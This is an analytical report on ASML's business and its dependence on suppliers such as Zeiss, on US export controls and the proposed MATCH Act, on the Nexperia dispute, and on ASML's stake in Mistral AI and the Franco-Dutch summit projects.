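ASML's third-quarter sales were 56 per cent higher than the €7.5 billion it reported a year earlier (ASML, 2025). More than a quarter of sales, €3.29 billion, came from servicing and upgrading machines that customers already owned, according to *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026). Upgrades are attractive when new machines are scarce, because many are mainly software and raise output almost at once.

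ASML can build about 65 standard EUV machines and 130 immersion machines in 2026. ASML (2026) announced with its July results that it would add 30 per cent to both figures for 2027 and was looking into another 30 per cent for 2028. That would mean roughly 85 EUV machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. By October the company was warning that even this would not meet demand.

ASML's orders have become harder to track. The company reported €5.4 billion in new orders for the third quarter of 2025, including €3.6 billion for EUV, but by spring 2026 it had stopped publishing its charts of new orders, as heise online noted in *Lithography systems*. The last large figure is a backlog of €38.8 billion at the end of 2025, more than that year's sales. In a video interview that ASML (2026) released in July, Fouquet said that the company had nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027 and a large number for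 2028. Some customers have since shown interest in machines for 2029 and 2030. Nordqvist rightly adds that this interest may not lead to sales, and that customers can still change their forecasts before delivery.

AI drives this demand through both processors and memory chips, which must supply data to AI accelerators fast enough for them to be useful. Fouquet expected ASML's revenue from advanced foundries, which make the processors, to grow by about 25 per cent in 2026 as they expanded 3- to 5-nanometre production and started making 2-nanometre chips. He expected revenue from memory makers to rise by 75 per cent. According to heise online, memory makers already accounted for half of ASML's revenue in the first quarter, and South Korea, home to Samsung and SK Hynix, accounted for 45 per cent.

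In its annual report, ASML expected high-volume production with high-aperture EUV machines to begin in 2027, but in July it announced that Intel was already using them to make some of its most advanced products.

ASML has few customers, and nearly all of them are outside Europe. In 2025, €28.1 billion of its sales went to Asia, €4.1 billion to the United States and €0.5 billion, or about 1.5 per cent of the total, to Europe, the Middle East and Africa together, according to its tax report for that year. China was the largest market, ahead of Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, though ASML expected China's share of sales to be only about 20 per cent in 2026. One customer accounted for 23.9 per cent of all sales in 2025, or €7.8 billion, and the two largest for 38 per cent. ASML does not name them, but TSMC is almost certainly one.

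Research is the most clearly Dutch part of ASML. The company spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, up from €2.0 billion in 2019, and ASML's *Q2 2026 financial results* (2026) include another €1.3 billion for that quarter. About 70 per cent of its 16,400 research staff work in the Netherlands and 21 per cent in the United States. Its Dutch subsidiary, ASML Netherlands, owns 95 per cent of the group's more than 18,000 patents.

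### What ASML depends on

ASML designs and assembles its machines but buys most of their parts from about 5,100 suppliers. Many of the parts have only one supplier, particularly in EUV, where the components are so specialised that a second supplier would rarely be worth the cost.

The most important supplier is Carl Zeiss SMT, a German company that makes all of ASML's lenses and mirrors. Its capacity limits how many lithography machines ASML can build. ASML writes in its annual report that it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business if Zeiss ended the relationship or could not produce for a long time. Another German company, Trumpf, builds the lasers that vaporise the tin.

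ASML's dependence on Zeiss and Trumpf is less of a weakness than it looks, because neither company has another buyer for its EUV technology and ASML owns nearly a quarter of Zeiss SMT. Both suppliers are also in the EU, so a foreign government could not easily order them to stop supplying ASML. EUV is more accurately described as a Dutch-German technology than a Dutch one, which is another reason Germany's absence among the hosts in Paris stands out.

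ASML's dependence on the United States is more awkward, because its operations there are subject to American law, which gives the US government a way to influence where the finished machines go. In 2013 ASML bought Cymer, a San Diego light source company whose engineers were essential in making EUV powerful enough for factories. ASML still manufactures in San Diego and in Wilton, Connecticut, and the managers who decide strategy for Cymer's DUV light sources work in the United States.

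### How much leverage this gives Europe

TSMC and Samsung cannot expand their most advanced production without new EUV machines, and Nvidia cannot get its newest chips without them. ASML's monopoly therefore gives foreign governments and companies a good reason to stay on reasonable terms with the Netherlands, though it is much less useful as a threat.

If the Dutch government, perhaps with EU backing, withheld ASML's machines from Taiwan or the United States in a trade dispute, ASML would lose customers it could not replace, because Europe buys so few. The resulting shortage of AI chips would also affect European companies, which order theirs from the same factories. The United States could respond by withholding design software, etching machines and inspection equipment, which European chipmakers also need, or the American parts in ASML's own products. Japan has similar control over the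 supply of photoresist.

The effect would also be slow. Roughly 95 per cent of the machines ASML has sold over the past 30 years are still in use, and a factory that cannot buy new ones keeps running those it has. Withholding service and spare parts would hurt a customer sooner, especially with EUV machines, which need constant maintenance. But doing this to a friendly customer would give every other customer a strong reason to fund the development of an alternative.

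A more constructive idea would be to use ASML's presence to build an advanced chip industry in Europe. The main obstacle is that Europe has no company that knows how to run hundreds of process steps at the leading edge, and too few customers to keep an advanced chip factory full. Such a factory costs tens of billions of euros and loses money whenever it is partly idle. A European foundry could order ASML's machines like anyone else, but because production for 2027 is nearly sold out, it would probably have to wait until 2028 or later.

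The closest Europe has to a factory for leading AI chips is Intel's plant in Leixlip, Ireland, which has used EUV in production since 2023. But Intel is American, and in 2025 it cancelled plans for a more advanced plant in Magdeburg, Germany. TSMC is building a factory in Dresden, with NXP, Bosch and Infineon as minority partners. It will make 12- to 28-nanometre chips, which suit cars and industrial equipment but are several generations too old for a leading AI accelerator.

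The gap in design is just as wide. Axelera AI in Eindhoven and VSORA near Paris both design chips for running AI models, but neither competes with Nvidia on chips for training large ones. Nvidia's lead also comes from software that developers have used for almost twenty years, so a European rival would need more than a good chip. The design centres that companies announced in Paris are meant to address the design gap.

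These gaps explain why making the key machine has not given Europe a share of AI chip production. ASML earns a great deal from the AI boom. Most of its research jobs are in the Netherlands, and €1.15 billion of the €1.66 billion it paid in income tax in 2025 went to the Dutch treasury. But the machines it ships from Veldhoven to Taiwan add to the computing capacity of TSMC's customers, who are mostly American.

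### What France adds

The French chip industry centres on Grenoble, in the Alps. Its largest company is STMicroelectronics, a Franco-Italian group headquartered in Geneva, with the French and Italian states as major shareholders. Like NXP, it makes chips for cars and industry. Its plant at Crolles, near Grenoble, uses older processes that do not need EUV.

Soitec, a few kilometres away in Bernin, makes wafers with a thin layer of silicon on top of an insulator. It shoots hydrogen ions into one wafer, bonds that wafer to another, and splits it along the layer the ions weakened, leaving a very thin film behind. Transistors on such a film leak less current, which is useful in phones, cars and battery-powered devices. The method came from CEA-Leti, a public research institute in Grenoble whose researchers founded Soitec in 1992. CEA-Leti still develops chip technology and tests it on production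 equipment before companies adopt it.

France has a small part in AI hardware. STMicroelectronics has worked with Amazon on chips that send data between processors as light instead of electricity, and Soitec makes suitable wafers for them. These optical links matter more as data centres grow, because tens of thousands of accelerators have to exchange data while they train a model. But this is a supporting technology, and neither company has a position comparable to ASML's.

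The Dutch and French chip industries complement each other only in part. The Dutch are strong in machines and the French in wafers and public research, and each can use what the other has. NXP, for example, has built processors on the type of silicon that Soitec and CEA-Leti developed. But NXP and STMicroelectronics compete for many of the same car manufacturers, and in 2025 STMicroelectronics agreed to buy part of NXP's sensor business for up to $950 million. Most importantly, neither country has a leading-edge chip factory or a major designer of AI accelerators, and working together does not make up for either gap.

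Quantum computing is a better fit because no country has a finished industry yet. During Macron's visit on 2 September, the Dutch research organisation TNO and the French company Quobly signed an agreement in front of both leaders, according to IO+'s *Macron bezoekt ASML in strijd om Europese chipsoevereiniteit* (2026). Quobly, which grew out of research at CEA-Leti and its partners, wants to build quantum computers from silicon, using methods close to those of ordinary chip factories. TNO will give it access to measurement data, simulations and facilities for testing devices at extremely low temperatures. The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intent rather than an order, and it will not help train AI models soon.

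The strongest link between the countries is the investment by ASML, the Dutch machine maker, in Mistral, the French AI company. ASML put in €1.3 billion in 2025 and became Mistral's largest shareholder, with about 11 per cent. It wants to use AI models in its products and research, and has plenty of uses for them because its machines rely on software that predicts how light will distort a pattern and corrects the settings for each exposure. The deal gave Mistral capital and a demanding industrial customer, but not chips. Mistral planned to fill the large data centre it announced south of Paris that year with 18,000 Nvidia chips.

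## American export controls and the dispute over ASML

ASML needs a Dutch licence to export its more advanced machines. Because these machines also contain American parts and technology, the US government can claim a say in where they go. The Dutch and US governments have tightened the limits on sales to China several times since 2019, mostly by negotiation. The MATCH Act, the bill that Jetten attacked in Paris, would give the Dutch a deadline for the next set of limits and require the US Commerce Department to impose them itself if the Dutch missed it.

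### Who decides what ASML may export

ASML applies to the Dutch customs service for export licences, and the foreign ministry decides each case. EUV machines are on the EU's common list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The less advanced DUV immersion machines were not on that list, so the Dutch government required licences for them under national rules, starting with the newest models.

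| Equipment | Dutch licence for export outside the EU |
| --- | --- |
| EUV machines | Required; ASML has never sold one to China |
| Immersion machines, NXT:2000i and newer | Required since September 2023 |
| Immersion machines, NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Required since September 2024 |
| Some measuring and inspection equipment | Required since April 2025 |
| Older DUV machines without immersion | Not required |

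Under the licence requirement, the ministry can refuse an immersion machine to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips but approve one for a factory that makes older types. This is partly why ASML still sells so much in China.

American export controls apply to ASML through the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, which cover some goods that foreign companies make abroad. The regulations can cover a foreign product if American parts make up more than a set share of its value, normally 25 per cent for exports to China. Under the foreign direct product rule, they can also cover a product because its maker used American technology or software, even if it contains no American parts. Separate rules bar American citizens and residents, whoever employs them, from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. When those rules came out in October 2022, ASML told its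 American staff to stop serving customers in China.

The first dispute was over EUV machines. In 2019, after lobbying by the first Trump administration, the Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence to ship one to SMIC, China's largest foundry. The American rules of October 2022 restricted chips and chipmaking equipment much more broadly. In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding, and the first Dutch limits on immersion machines followed that September.

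A month later the United States went further on its own. For two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, it cut the permitted share of American content to zero if the buyer was a Chinese factory making advanced chips. The rule exempted countries that controlled the same machines themselves. In September 2024 the Dutch government used this exemption to regain the decision over these exports. It adopted much of the American restriction as its own licence requirement, and ASML now applied to The Hague instead of Washington.

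In December 2024 the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment but exempted the Netherlands and Japan. The Commerce Department then largely stopped expanding the controls. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes an administration that was reluctant to update them and even considered loosening them, while Congress began to write its own.

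### What ASML sells in China

China's share of ASML's sales rose most steeply while governments were tightening the limits.

| Year | Sales to China | Share of total sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | €1.4 billion | 12% |
| 2020 | €2.3 billion | 17% |
| 2021 | €2.7 billion | 15% |
| 2022 | €2.9 billion | 14% |
| 2023 | €7.3 billion | 26% |
| 2024 | €10.2 billion | 36% |
| 2025 | almost €10 billion | about 30% |
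| 2026 (forecast) | about €9 billion | about 20% |

Chinese chipmakers had ordered large numbers of DUV machines, partly to get them before new restrictions took effect. ASML could deliver them in 2023 and 2024 because customers elsewhere were postponing their orders.

China's share of ASML's sales is expected to fall to 20 per cent in 2026, mostly because the AI boom is increasing sales in other countries. Twenty per cent of the €44–45 billion in sales that ASML forecast in October is about €9 billion, only slightly less than its sales to China in 2025. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk from the bill at up to $9 billion.

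### What the MATCH Act would require

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman from Washington state, introduced the bill on 2 April 2026 with cosponsors from both parties. Senator Pete Ricketts, also a Republican, followed on 13 April with a similar bill, and his cosponsors included the Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer. Under the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), the process would run as follows:

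1. Within 60 days, the Commerce and State departments list the equipment and the Chinese factories that the law covers.
2. Meanwhile, American diplomats urge allied countries that make such equipment to adopt matching controls.
3. After 150 days, the two departments certify for each ally whether it has done so. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps".
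4. If an ally has not complied and diplomacy has failed, the Commerce Department claims jurisdiction over that country's equipment and applies the American limits to it.
5. If the ally later adopts equivalent controls, the department may lift its own. It has to bring them back within 60 days of finding that the ally has weakened them.

Matching controls would require allies to refuse licences for covered machines anywhere in China, not only at suspect factories. The covered equipment includes every DUV immersion machine, certain tools for depositing and etching layers, and everything that already needs a licence. Allies would also have to stop nearly all exports to factories that make advanced chips and to all plants of certain companies, including SMIC, Huawei and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Foreign-owned factories already operating in China, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, are exempt from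 the countrywide limits.

The bill also covers servicing, which it defines to include repairs, calibration, software updates, training and remote advice. The hundreds of DUV machines ASML has sold in China need regular maintenance.

The original bill in the U.S. House of Representatives is the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026). Later in April, Baumgartner proposed a softer replacement, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

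| | Original House bill | House replacement text | Senate bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| New machines | Licences refused | Licences normally refused | Licences refused |
| Servicing at listed factories | Licences refused | Licence required | Licences refused |
| Expires after five years | Yes | Yes | No |

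*US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*, a Reuters report, attributes the changes in the House to resistance from allies and American technology companies. The revised bill kept the countrywide limit on ASML's immersion machines.

ASML could hardly escape the law by replacing its American suppliers. All versions cover foreign products that have any American content or contain a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. Almost every modern chip fits that description, so almost every machine with a computer in it would be covered. The Commerce Department could also act indirectly, by restricting what ASML may do with essential parts that already fall under American law, such as the light sources that ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes in San Diego.

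Germany would probably come under the same pressure. The bill counts components as equipment, and the House replacement text directs officials to examine optics and lasers, which ASML buys from the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf.

### The tie to the defence bill

Congress would probably not have voted on the MATCH Act as a separate bill before the end of the year. Its supporters have attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets American defence policy and authorises military spending. Congress has passed one every year for more than sixty years. Both chambers vote on the whole package, and the president cannot veto only part of it. Donald Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

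The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports it. By July, the act was due to go into the Senate's defence bill with two bills on AI chips (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Semafor reported in the summer that the White House opposed all three bills. By mid-October, when Cooper and Burke compared the two chambers' defence bills in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), the full House had passed its version and the Senate's had cleared committee.

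A smuggling scandal in November then strengthened supporters of tougher controls. Reiners (2026) argues in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* that new revelations about Nvidia chips reaching China through Singapore weakened Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, previously the most influential opponent of such controls. He writes that the MATCH Act had looked unlikely to pass before then.

On 3 December, the day after the Paris summit, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that negotiators could release the final text within days. According to Faisal, allies would have 150 days, and ASML could service restricted machines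 in China only with American permission. The final wording could still change these terms.

The Dutch news agency ANP expected a vote in mid-December. The agency saw almost no chance that the bill would fail as long as it stayed in the defence package, according to Dagblad010.

### The sponsors' case

The bill's sponsors see AI as a military technology and advanced chips as the part of it that China finds hardest to replace. They think controlling chipmaking machines is one of the best ways to keep America's lead, because China can smuggle in finished chips but has no equivalent of ASML. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article hostile to the bill from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, quotes Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, as arguing in April that without these tools "China can't make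 their own chips". Mast expected this to remain true for years.

The sponsors' second argument is that the current limits have gaps. An immersion machine bought for older chips can also make advanced ones if the factory splits the pattern into several exposures. SMIC used this method, without EUV, to make the 7-nanometre processor in a phone Huawei sold in 2023. A rule that depends on the buyer's stated purpose is hard to enforce because someone has to check what happens inside each factory, which a countrywide rule would make unnecessary. The ban on helping Chinese equipment makers follows from the same reasoning, since those companies could eventually make the controls useless.

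Supporters also appeal to fairness. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between American and allied controls. American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research are barred from supplying or servicing certain Chinese factories that Dutch and Japanese companies still can. This complaint is fair for etching and deposition equipment but much weaker for lithography, because no American company makes machines that compete with ASML's.

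Finally, many in Congress do not trust the administration to act. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* presents the bill as an attempt to write the controls into law so that the Commerce Department can no longer decide whether to impose them. The Senate version calls a diplomatic agreement "the best and most sustainable path to alignment", but the sponsors believe allies will negotiate seriously only if they face a deadline with consequences.

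There is strong evidence of a gap in the export controls, especially the Huawei phone. It is less certain that new limits would close the gap, because Chinese factories already own many immersion machines. Much would depend on the limits on servicing those machines, which negotiators have softened more than the other limits.

### The Dutch reply

Jetten called the bill unwise and argued beside Macron on 2 December that the United States and Europe need each other and that existing agreements are enough to address concerns about exports of advanced technology. People's Daily Online also quotes him criticising the bill as unilateral and "extra-jurisdictional". His government has long said that the Netherlands has some of the strictest export controls in Europe.

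The main Dutch objection is that the Netherlands must make its own export decisions, a position Foreign Minister Berendsen repeated in Beijing on 25 November. The government had lobbied against the bill since June, and in mid-November it called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). Dutch members of parliament have backed the government, and some want European measures to protect companies like ASML. One member, Nicole Maes, called the bill a disaster for ASML and therefore for the Dutch economy, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026).

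At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, France, Germany, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch position. Several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, told reporters that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that Europe's existing controls had no leaks.

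This last claim does not address the sponsors' point. SMIC could legally buy immersion machines until the Netherlands restricted them, so it did not need to smuggle them in. The controls may have worked as written and still have allowed China to make advanced chips. The argument about sovereignty is stronger, but it does not establish what the Dutch limits should be.

ASML has repeatedly criticised the bill, saying it would speed up the development of Chinese equipment and so defeat its own purpose, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Digitimes. Losing access to ASML would give Chinese chipmakers more reason to buy from local suppliers. However, China was already spending heavily on its own lithography machines under the current rules, so the bill's additional effect is hard to estimate. ASML also has a commercial interest in opposing the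 bill.

ASML may lose less than the value of its Chinese sales, because it cannot meet demand for its machines in 2027 and could probably sell some of the immersion machines meant for China to other customers. It could not replace the income from servicing machines in China this way, and some Chinese customers buy types of machine that are in less demand elsewhere.

ANP does not quote Macron on the bill, but says it would be bad for France too, because France has a large chip industry. But French companies mostly make chips and wafers, not the machines the bill is about, so France has less at stake than the Netherlands or Germany. The clearest French statement came from the trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, who said after the November meeting, "Of course we are worried," but added that France would wait to see what Congress decided.

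### Nexperia: pressure from both sides

The Dutch had learned a year earlier how quickly they could get caught between Washington and Beijing. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes cheap, simple chips, and carmakers use hundreds of them in every vehicle. It was once part of NXP, and the Chinese company Wingtech has owned it since 2019.

In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on its Entity List of companies that need a licence to receive American technology. On 29 September 2025 it extended these restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one, including Wingtech's subsidiary Nexperia. American officials had already told the Dutch government in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, to get an exemption.

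On 30 September the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act of 1952 to take the power to block decisions at Nexperia. No minister had applied the law in this way before. A week later, at the request of Nexperia's European managers, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares under the control of an administrator. The minister said he had acted because of bad management and the risk that technology would leave Europe, and denied that the United States had prompted him. The American request is documented, but there is no proof that it caused the intervention.

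China retaliated on 4 October by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packages about 70 per cent of the company's products. Within weeks carmakers ran short of chips, and Honda cut production in North America. The dispute eased mainly because of a deal between Trump and Xi Jinping at the end of October. The United States suspended its ownership rule for a year, and China began to allow exports for civilian use. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November.

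That ended the government's intervention, but the fight over the company continued. The Dutch headquarters withheld wafers from the Chinese plants, and the Chinese side acted independently. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management and kept Zhang suspended.

The MATCH Act could put ASML in a similar position. In April 2026 China adopted regulations that allow it to retaliate against foreign laws that it believes unlawfully apply outside their own countries. If ASML stopped servicing Chinese machines on American orders, China might punish the company or the Netherlands. Reiners thinks Beijing would probably retaliate against the Dutch to discourage other countries from siding with Washington, and points out that China's 2025 limits on rare earths also hurt European companies. A few weeks without Nexperia's products stopped car production, even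 though they were cheap and unremarkable.

### What French support can change in Washington

France can do little about the vote. No member of Congress depends on French support, and few would reject the defence bill over one provision on chipmaking machines. Congressional leaders had nearly settled the matter by the time Jetten spoke in Paris, and Scott's endorsement the next day suggests that the criticism did not slow them.

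Earlier pressure seems to have had some effect. The House softened its bill in April after allies and American companies objected, and negotiators later eased the rules on servicing. It is impossible to tell how much of this was due to foreign governments, because American technology companies were also lobbying, and they employ voters and run factories in the United States.

France could matter more if the EU considered retaliation. Since 2023 the EU has had an anti-coercion instrument, a law that allows it to restrict trade with a country that uses economic pressure to force a policy on a member state. The MATCH Act arguably counts as such pressure. France has long favoured using the instrument, but this needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The six countries that spoke out on 30 November have about 45 per cent of the population,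 and opposing a bill is much easier than starting a trade dispute with the United States over it.

The Dutch would have their best opportunity to negotiate after the bill became law, when they would have 150 days, or up to 240 with an extension, to reach a deal with the US administration. The administration had not wanted the law, Reiners expects the White House to have discretion over how strictly to apply it, and Trump wants good relations with Xi. The Netherlands could seek generous servicing licences or a narrower list of factories, and it would have a better chance if France and Germany negotiated alongside it. Germany's help would probably matter more than France's, because Zeiss and Trumpf make parts that ASML cannot replace.

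Even a successful negotiation would probably end in a compromise like that of 2024, when the Netherlands kept control of its licences by adopting much of what Washington wanted. French support could win the Dutch better terms, but it is unlikely to preserve the case-by-case approach that Jetten defended in Paris.

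## What the eight companies promised

Reports from the summit describe four joint projects: computing capacity for AI, chip design centres, low-emission aircraft, and AI models for designing and testing cars. They give no budget or deadline for any of them. The strongest tie between the companies is the Dutch company ASML's stake in the French company Mistral AI. ASML bought about a ninth of Mistral in September 2025, more than a year before the summit.

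### ASML's stake in Mistral

ASML paid €1.3 billion for its shares in Mistral, about three quarters of the €1.7 billion funding round it led. The round valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, so ASML's stake was about 11 per cent, the figure in its announcement (ASML, 2025). Free Malaysia Today's *Mistral AI raises €1.7bil as ASML becomes its top shareholder* (2025) called ASML the main shareholder, but 11 per cent is far from control. ASML also received one seat on Mistral's Strategic Committee, where ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, can advise on strategy and technology. The announcement does not mention a seat on the board of directors or a veto.

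Both companies gave commercial reasons. They signed a long-term agreement to explore the use of Mistral's models in ASML's products, research and operations. Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said the partnership went beyond the usual supplier-customer relationship. Mensch, his counterpart at Mistral, expected it to raise Mistral's value in the AI market. *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025), a notice from the French state investor Caisse des Dépôts, says that Mistral meant to spend the money on research and that the round "reaffirms the company's independence". Neither announcement mentions European sovereignty.

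Dassen explained the choice more fully in ASML's *Financial performance*, part of its 2025 annual report. He praised Mistral's language model for helping to write software and Mistral's staff for understanding how ASML's engineers work. ASML's machines depend heavily on software because they have to be accurate to the nanometre, and a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can affect that accuracy. ASML wants AI models to assess such influences on each wafer. It also uses AI to diagnose faults in customers' machines and to plan its own production. Dassen did not say which of these uses rely on Mistral or how much time they have saved, so his account shows that ASML is a real customer but not that the partnership has improved its machines.

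ASML's investment in Mistral has gained value on paper. In September 2026 Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to Mealha (2026), *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round*. Samsung, one of ASML's customers, led the round. TNW's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* reports that ASML also took part but does not give its new share. If ASML had bought nothing, the new shares, which make up a seventh of the company, would have reduced its stake to about 9.5 per cent, worth about €2 billion. Samsung would have had to supply at least two thirds of the round to overtake ASML, which is unlikely because it had two co-leaders.

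One co-leader of Mistral's round was the Scaleup Europe Fund, a fund of roughly €5 billion that the European Commission set up so that large technology companies would not have to raise money abroad. Six days before Mistral announced the round, Macron and Jetten issued a joint statement in Eindhoven, published by the Government of the Netherlands, that called on the fund to make large equity investments in promising European companies. The fund must have decided to invest in Mistral before that statement. Its investment meant that Mistral had EU-backed money before the summit began.

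### Mistral's models and data centres

Mistral, founded in 2023, sells general-purpose language models and specialised ones, such as Mistral OCR for reading documents and Voxtral for speech. It also trains custom models on customers' own data. Many of its models are open, so customers can download, adapt and run them on their own computers. According to Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026), most customers run its models inside their own data centres and cloud environments.

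This suits manufacturers that do not want to send confidential designs to an outside company. Mistral has more than 125 large customers in 20 countries, including Airbus and ASML, and expects its annual recurring revenue to pass one billion by the end of 2026. Its valuation is still far lower than those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

In August Mistral decided to offer other developers' open models as well, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its idea of sovereignty is therefore more about who controls the computers and data than about where a model comes from. The decision also suggests that Mistral's own models do not meet all its customers' needs.

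Mistral is spending €4 billion on data centres, Mealha reported. It borrowed $830 million from seven banks for one outside Paris and sold some of that centre's capacity to industrial groups before building it.

| Site or target | Size | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris | 44 MW | First 18,000 Nvidia chips running |
| Sweden | Not stated | Under construction |
| All Mistral capacity in Europe by 2027 | 200 MW | Target |
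| All Mistral capacity in Europe by 2030 | Up to 1,000 MW | Target that depends on customers' commitments |
| Campus AI, with Nvidia and investors | 1,400 MW | Planned |
| Project with ASML from the Paris summit | Not stated | Announced |

NVIDIA gives the figures for Bruyères-le-Châtel, the 2027 target and Campus AI. If the 18,000 chips use all 44 megawatts, each needs about 2.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking. At that rate, 1,000 megawatts would run about 400,000 chips. The real number would probably be lower, since newer chips tend to draw more power.

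Mensch told reporters in September that Mistral eventually wanted to rely entirely on capacity it builds itself, and that the computing power it owns would "grow around 100%" in five years. He probably meant that Mistral would own about 100 per cent of the computing power it uses, since doubling its capacity would leave it far short of its published targets.

Reaching 1,000 megawatts would cost tens of billions of euros at current prices, several times what Mistral has raised. Mistral therefore needs partners with large balance sheets, and ASML is one of the few such companies in Europe that already own part of it.

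### The computing project with ASML

In Paris, ASML and Mistral promised to build up computing capacity for advanced AI models and to keep essential AI infrastructure in Europe, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Neither the Hürriyet report nor *Intelligence artificielle* (Yehaiten, 2026), an article on the French business site Econostrum, gives a site, size, cost or opening date. They also don't specify what each company will contribute or whether the capacity is in addition to what Mistral had already planned.

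ASML cannot supply the processors. It sells lithography machines to foundries and has no claim on the chips they make, so it cannot reserve part of TSMC's production for a European data centre. If Mistral wants Nvidia processors, it has to get them from Nvidia or a company that builds servers with them.

ASML can contribute money and demand, however. A data centre costs a great deal before it earns anything, and banks lend more readily if customers have already agreed to pay for the capacity. In August Mistral announced a scheme that works this way:

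1. A group of large companies and institutions commits to buying computing capacity from Mistral for several years.
2. Mistral adds up the commitments and uses them to decide how much to build and where.
3. The participants receive "European Compute Units", which they can spend on any of Mistral's computing products as their needs change.

Mistral says that no participant could secure infrastructure on this scale alone. Its announcement includes endorsements from Fouquet and from the heads of the shipping group CMA CGM, the travel technology company Amadeus and Caisse des Dépôts, but no figures for how much any of them has agreed to buy.

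The Paris project may well be ASML's part in this scheme. Both have the same partners and purpose, and they were announced less than four months apart. But the reports from the summit do not link the two, and ASML could also be planning to buy part of a data centre or lend money for one.

In 2025 Fouquet called any gain for European sovereignty an additional benefit of the Mistral deal, but in August 2026 he praised Mistral for building Europe's "capacity to develop and run AI on its own terms". ASML may have become more worried about access to AI after the American restrictions in June, or Fouquet may just have been endorsing a partner in terms that appeal to European governments.

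The data centre would almost certainly use Nvidia chips. Mistral's site near Paris does, Nvidia is a shareholder in Mistral and a partner in Campus AI, and no European company makes a competitive chip for training large models. Microsoft, another American shareholder, has agreed to fund some capacity.

Even with American chips, a European data centre would let Mistral decide who uses it and which models run there, and a foreign government could not switch it off by ordering an American cloud company to stop serving Europe. But Mistral would need new chips every few years to keep up, and the US government could restrict their sale. The project would protect European users much better against a sudden loss of service than against a long dispute with Washington.

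### Chip design centres

BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML said they would create large chip design centres. According to the Élysée, the centres will develop high-performance semiconductors for AI in cars, aerospace and robotics. Such chips run trained AI models inside a vehicle or machine, often on limited power and without a reliable connection to a data centre. They would not replace the Nvidia chips that Mistral uses to train its models.

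A design centre needs engineers, software and computers, but no clean room. The engineers describe in code what the chip should do, then simulate the design to find mistakes. Software turns the description into a physical layout of millions or billions of transistors and checks that the signals arrive on time. The engineers then send the layout to a foundry, which makes the masks and the first test chips. Fixing a mistake found at this stage can take months and, for an advanced chip, cost many millions of euros.

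BMW wants more control over a part it now buys. The main driver-assistance processor in its newest electric cars comes from Qualcomm, an American company. Tesla has designed its own since 2019, which lets it match the chip to its software, but it has to spread the development cost over its own cars. BMW could share that cost with Airbus and Siemens if their needs were similar enough. They may not be, since an aircraft maker buys far fewer chips than a carmaker and has to get them through a much stricter safety approval.

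Siemens brings design software. It has around 13 per cent of the world market, according to the technology newsletter The Innovator, well behind the American companies Synopsys and Cadence. Although Siemens is German, its design software is subject to American law because it runs the business from Oregon. From May to July 2025, the US government barred all three companies from selling design software to China.

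ASML's role is the hardest to explain, because the company does not design processors. It does know better than almost anyone which patterns a factory can print reliably, and designers could use this knowledge to avoid layouts that lead to faulty chips. But foundries already give their customers detailed rules for this purpose.

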